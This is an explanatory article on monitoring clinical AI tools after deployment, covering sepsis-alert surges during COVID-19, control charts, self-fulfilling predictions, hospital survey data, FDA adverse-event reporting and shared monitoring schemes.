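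A change in labels or codes can stop software from working at all. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve pathways in the brain dropped to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the routing system no longer recognised them. The same can happen to a risk score that reads diagnosis codes if the hospital adopts a new set of codes.

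Staff also change their behaviour. The College gives an illustrative case in which a radiographer noticed an abnormality on a child's head scan but told nobody, assuming that the triage software would flag it. The software wasn't approved for children, and the report came hours late. The department then moved every child's head scan to the top of the list.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

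In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues followed the first version of Epic's sepsis model through the start of the pandemic. The table compares the week beginning three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week beginning three weeks after it.

| Daily average, 24 hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
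| Sepsis alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Sepsis alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But staff had more alerts to handle when the pandemic was already straining them, and many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, whereas COVID-19 is viral. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many.

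### How long a fall in sensitivity takes to show

Suppose the software at the 20,000-screen site deteriorates, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Over a year it finds 112 of the 160 cancers instead of 128. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 160) = 3.2 percentage points

A ten-point fall is therefore about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. In a single month the site sees about 13 cancers, and the standard error is 11 points. Unchanged software would find nine or fewer of the 13, a sensitivity of 69% or less, in one month out of four.

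The site also learns late about the cancers that the software missed. Where women are screened every two years, an interval cancer can appear up to two years after the screen. If the software deteriorated in January 2027, the site could not complete its figures for that year until the end of 2029. By then the software would have missed about 48 more cancers than expected, although a radiologist who also read the images would have caught some of them.

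### Signals that come sooner

A hospital can count flags every month without knowing who has cancer. The site examines about 1,667 women a month, and the software normally flags 2.1% of them, or about 35. A control chart plots the monthly rate against limits that chance alone would seldom cross. The usual rule is to investigate any month in which the rate falls outside

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

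where p is the normal flag rate and n is the number of women examined. Here the limits are 1.1% and 3.2%, or 18 and 53 flags. If nothing has changed, a false signal should come about once in 30 years. Real flag rates also vary for harmless reasons, such as the season, so a hospital with enough history should set its limits from its own past variation.

This rule would have worked in the pandemic. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert averaged 9.0% and varied little from week to week, which puts the upper limit at about 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week after the first case. The number of alerts per day was still slightly below its earlier average, so a chart of the number of alerts alone would not have shown the change. These figures are averages over 24 hospitals, and the chart for a single hospital would be noisier.

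The flag rate is a poor guide to missed cancers. If specificity at the screening site fell from 98.5% to 97%, flags would rise from about 35 to 60 a month, and the chart would probably signal in the first month. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the software would flag about one fewer woman each month, and the chart would not signal. The table lists other early signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
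|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | A jump or collapse in flags | Lost sensitivity when the disease is rare |
| Distribution of scores | A shift across all patients, flagged or not | Whether the patients or the software changed |
| Input quality | Unreadable images, missing values, a new scanner model | Errors on inputs that look normal |
| Disagreement with doctors | Cases where one of them is wrong | Errors that both make, or that doctors copy |

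The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits should prompt a review of the cases. A fall in disagreement can also be a concern, because high agreement may mean that doctors rely on the software too much, according to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*.

If the software clears patients without a doctor, the hospital cannot monitor it by measuring how often doctors disagree with it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images that the software classified as normal. This works for common abnormalities but not for rare ones. In the screening programme, about 1.6 of every 1,000 cleared women have cancer, and this would rise to about 2.5 if sensitivity fell to 70%. By the sample-size formula used for accuracy targets,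 radiologists would have to re-read about 22,000 images, more than the site clears in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would find more missed cancers for the same work by re-reading the cleared images with the highest scores.

### When a useful alert looks worse

Once doctors act on an alert, they change the outcome that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose that during a silent trial, when doctors can't see the alerts, the system flags 100 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate, and misses another 20 who deteriorate. The hospital then turns the alerts on, and early treatment prevents half of the 30 from deteriorating.

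| | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| All who deteriorate | 50 | 35 |

Both accuracy measures fall because the alert works. If a hospital recalibrated the model on the live data, it would halve the predicted risk of the patients the alert is helping. Some of them would then fall below the alert threshold, and doctors would no longer treat them early.

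Self-fulfilling predictions keep a harmful model looking accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would die with treatment and 80 without it. If a model gives each of them an 80% chance of dying and doctors therefore withhold treatment, 80 die, which is 30 more than if they had been treated, and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

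The hospital can avoid both errors by comparing the outcomes of patients for whom the alert sounded with those of similar patients for whom it was silent. The comparison is most reliable if the hospital chooses at random which alerts to silence. In the example above, suppose it silences the alert for a random tenth of 1,000 flagged patients. About 30 of those 100 would deteriorate (30%), compared with about 135 of the other 900 (15%), a difference of about three standard errors. About 15 of the 100 would deteriorate because the alert was silenced, so this is acceptable only while nobody knows whether the alert helps, and only with ethical approval. Switching the alert on ward by ward, in random order, gives a weaker comparison, but every ward eventually gets the alert.

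If a hospital can't randomise, it can compare patients who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups are almost equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggered an alert. This comparison needs many patients and shows the alert's effect only near the threshold. *AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under different decisions. The estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on information missing from the records.

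### What hospitals do in practice

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI through their electronic records. The table covers those hospitals.

| | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
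| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitored after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded, one person answered for each, and the models counted include billing and scheduling tools. The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were. In 74% of hospitals, several groups were accountable for evaluation, which may mean that checking is thorough or that nobody is in charge.

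A *Health Affairs* study, reported by Healthcare Dive, found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger groups tested more often. Small independent hospitals, whose patients may differ most from those in the software maker's study, are therefore the least likely to notice a problem.

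Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025. Of those hospitals, 73% got it only from sources other than the maker of their electronic records system, so monitoring may have to cover several suppliers. In an interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants did no monitoring, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Others commonly compared the software's results with radiologists' reports by hand.

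### What adverse-event reports contain

American makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions linked to their devices. Babic and colleagues found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose app. Makers classed 91% of the reports as malfunctions. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither death appeared related to the device. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional.

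Nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports, because nobody records how often hospitals use each device. The reports also can't capture the errors most typical of a classifier. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease when only 30 have it. No single result is a malfunction that could be reported, because one in five such patients would be healthy even if the device's predictions were accurate.

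Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 903 AI devices to the FDA's reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 devices. Makers had recalled 43 devices, including 22 of these 826, so about half the recalled devices had no warning in these public records. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was how people used the device, ahead of software faults.

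Adverse event reports are unreliable for medical devices generally. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes research that found at least 12,000 adverse events missing from the count because the FDA accepted incomplete, inaccurate and late reports. A lack of reports about a diagnostic product is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe.

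### Who should do the monitoring

Leeds Teaching Hospitals, an NHS trust, describes confusion over whether suppliers, clinicians or IT teams are responsible for monitoring. Makers already have legal duties after sale. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to build monitoring into their products. Their method runs several models alongside the product and warns the doctor when confidence is low, without needing to know the true diagnosis. It will miss errors that all the models share. Makers know when they change the software and can compare hospitals, but they rarely learn what happened to the patients, and they lose sales if they find a fault.

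Duke University (2026) argues that health systems are ethically and legally obliged to manage the risks of the AI they use. Hospitals learn what happened to their patients, but a single hospital has too few cases to measure a classifier's sensitivity quickly, and many hospitals lack the staff to measure it.

Shared monitoring solves the problem of small numbers at a single site. Ten sites like the one above would together see about 133 cancers a month, and a ten-percentage-point fall in sensitivity would be almost three standard errors in one month's cases, though they would still have to wait for interval cancers. Several such schemes exist or are starting. The American College of Radiology runs a monitoring programme called Assess-AI. Leeds is involved in FAMOS, a service that would monitor products from many suppliers across hospitals, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring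 service (FAMOS)* reports testing it only in simulation. ECRI says it has an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. It is looking for hospitals to take part but has given no timetable.

A fault at one site can be hard to see in pooled figures. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% at one of the ten sites, for example after a scanner upgrade, pooled sensitivity would drop only to 79%. A shared laboratory is therefore best placed to catch a bad software update that reaches every hospital at once, and each hospital still has to monitor its own flag rate and inputs. The maker should have to tell the laboratory and the hospitals before it changes the software, so that they know which month's data to check.
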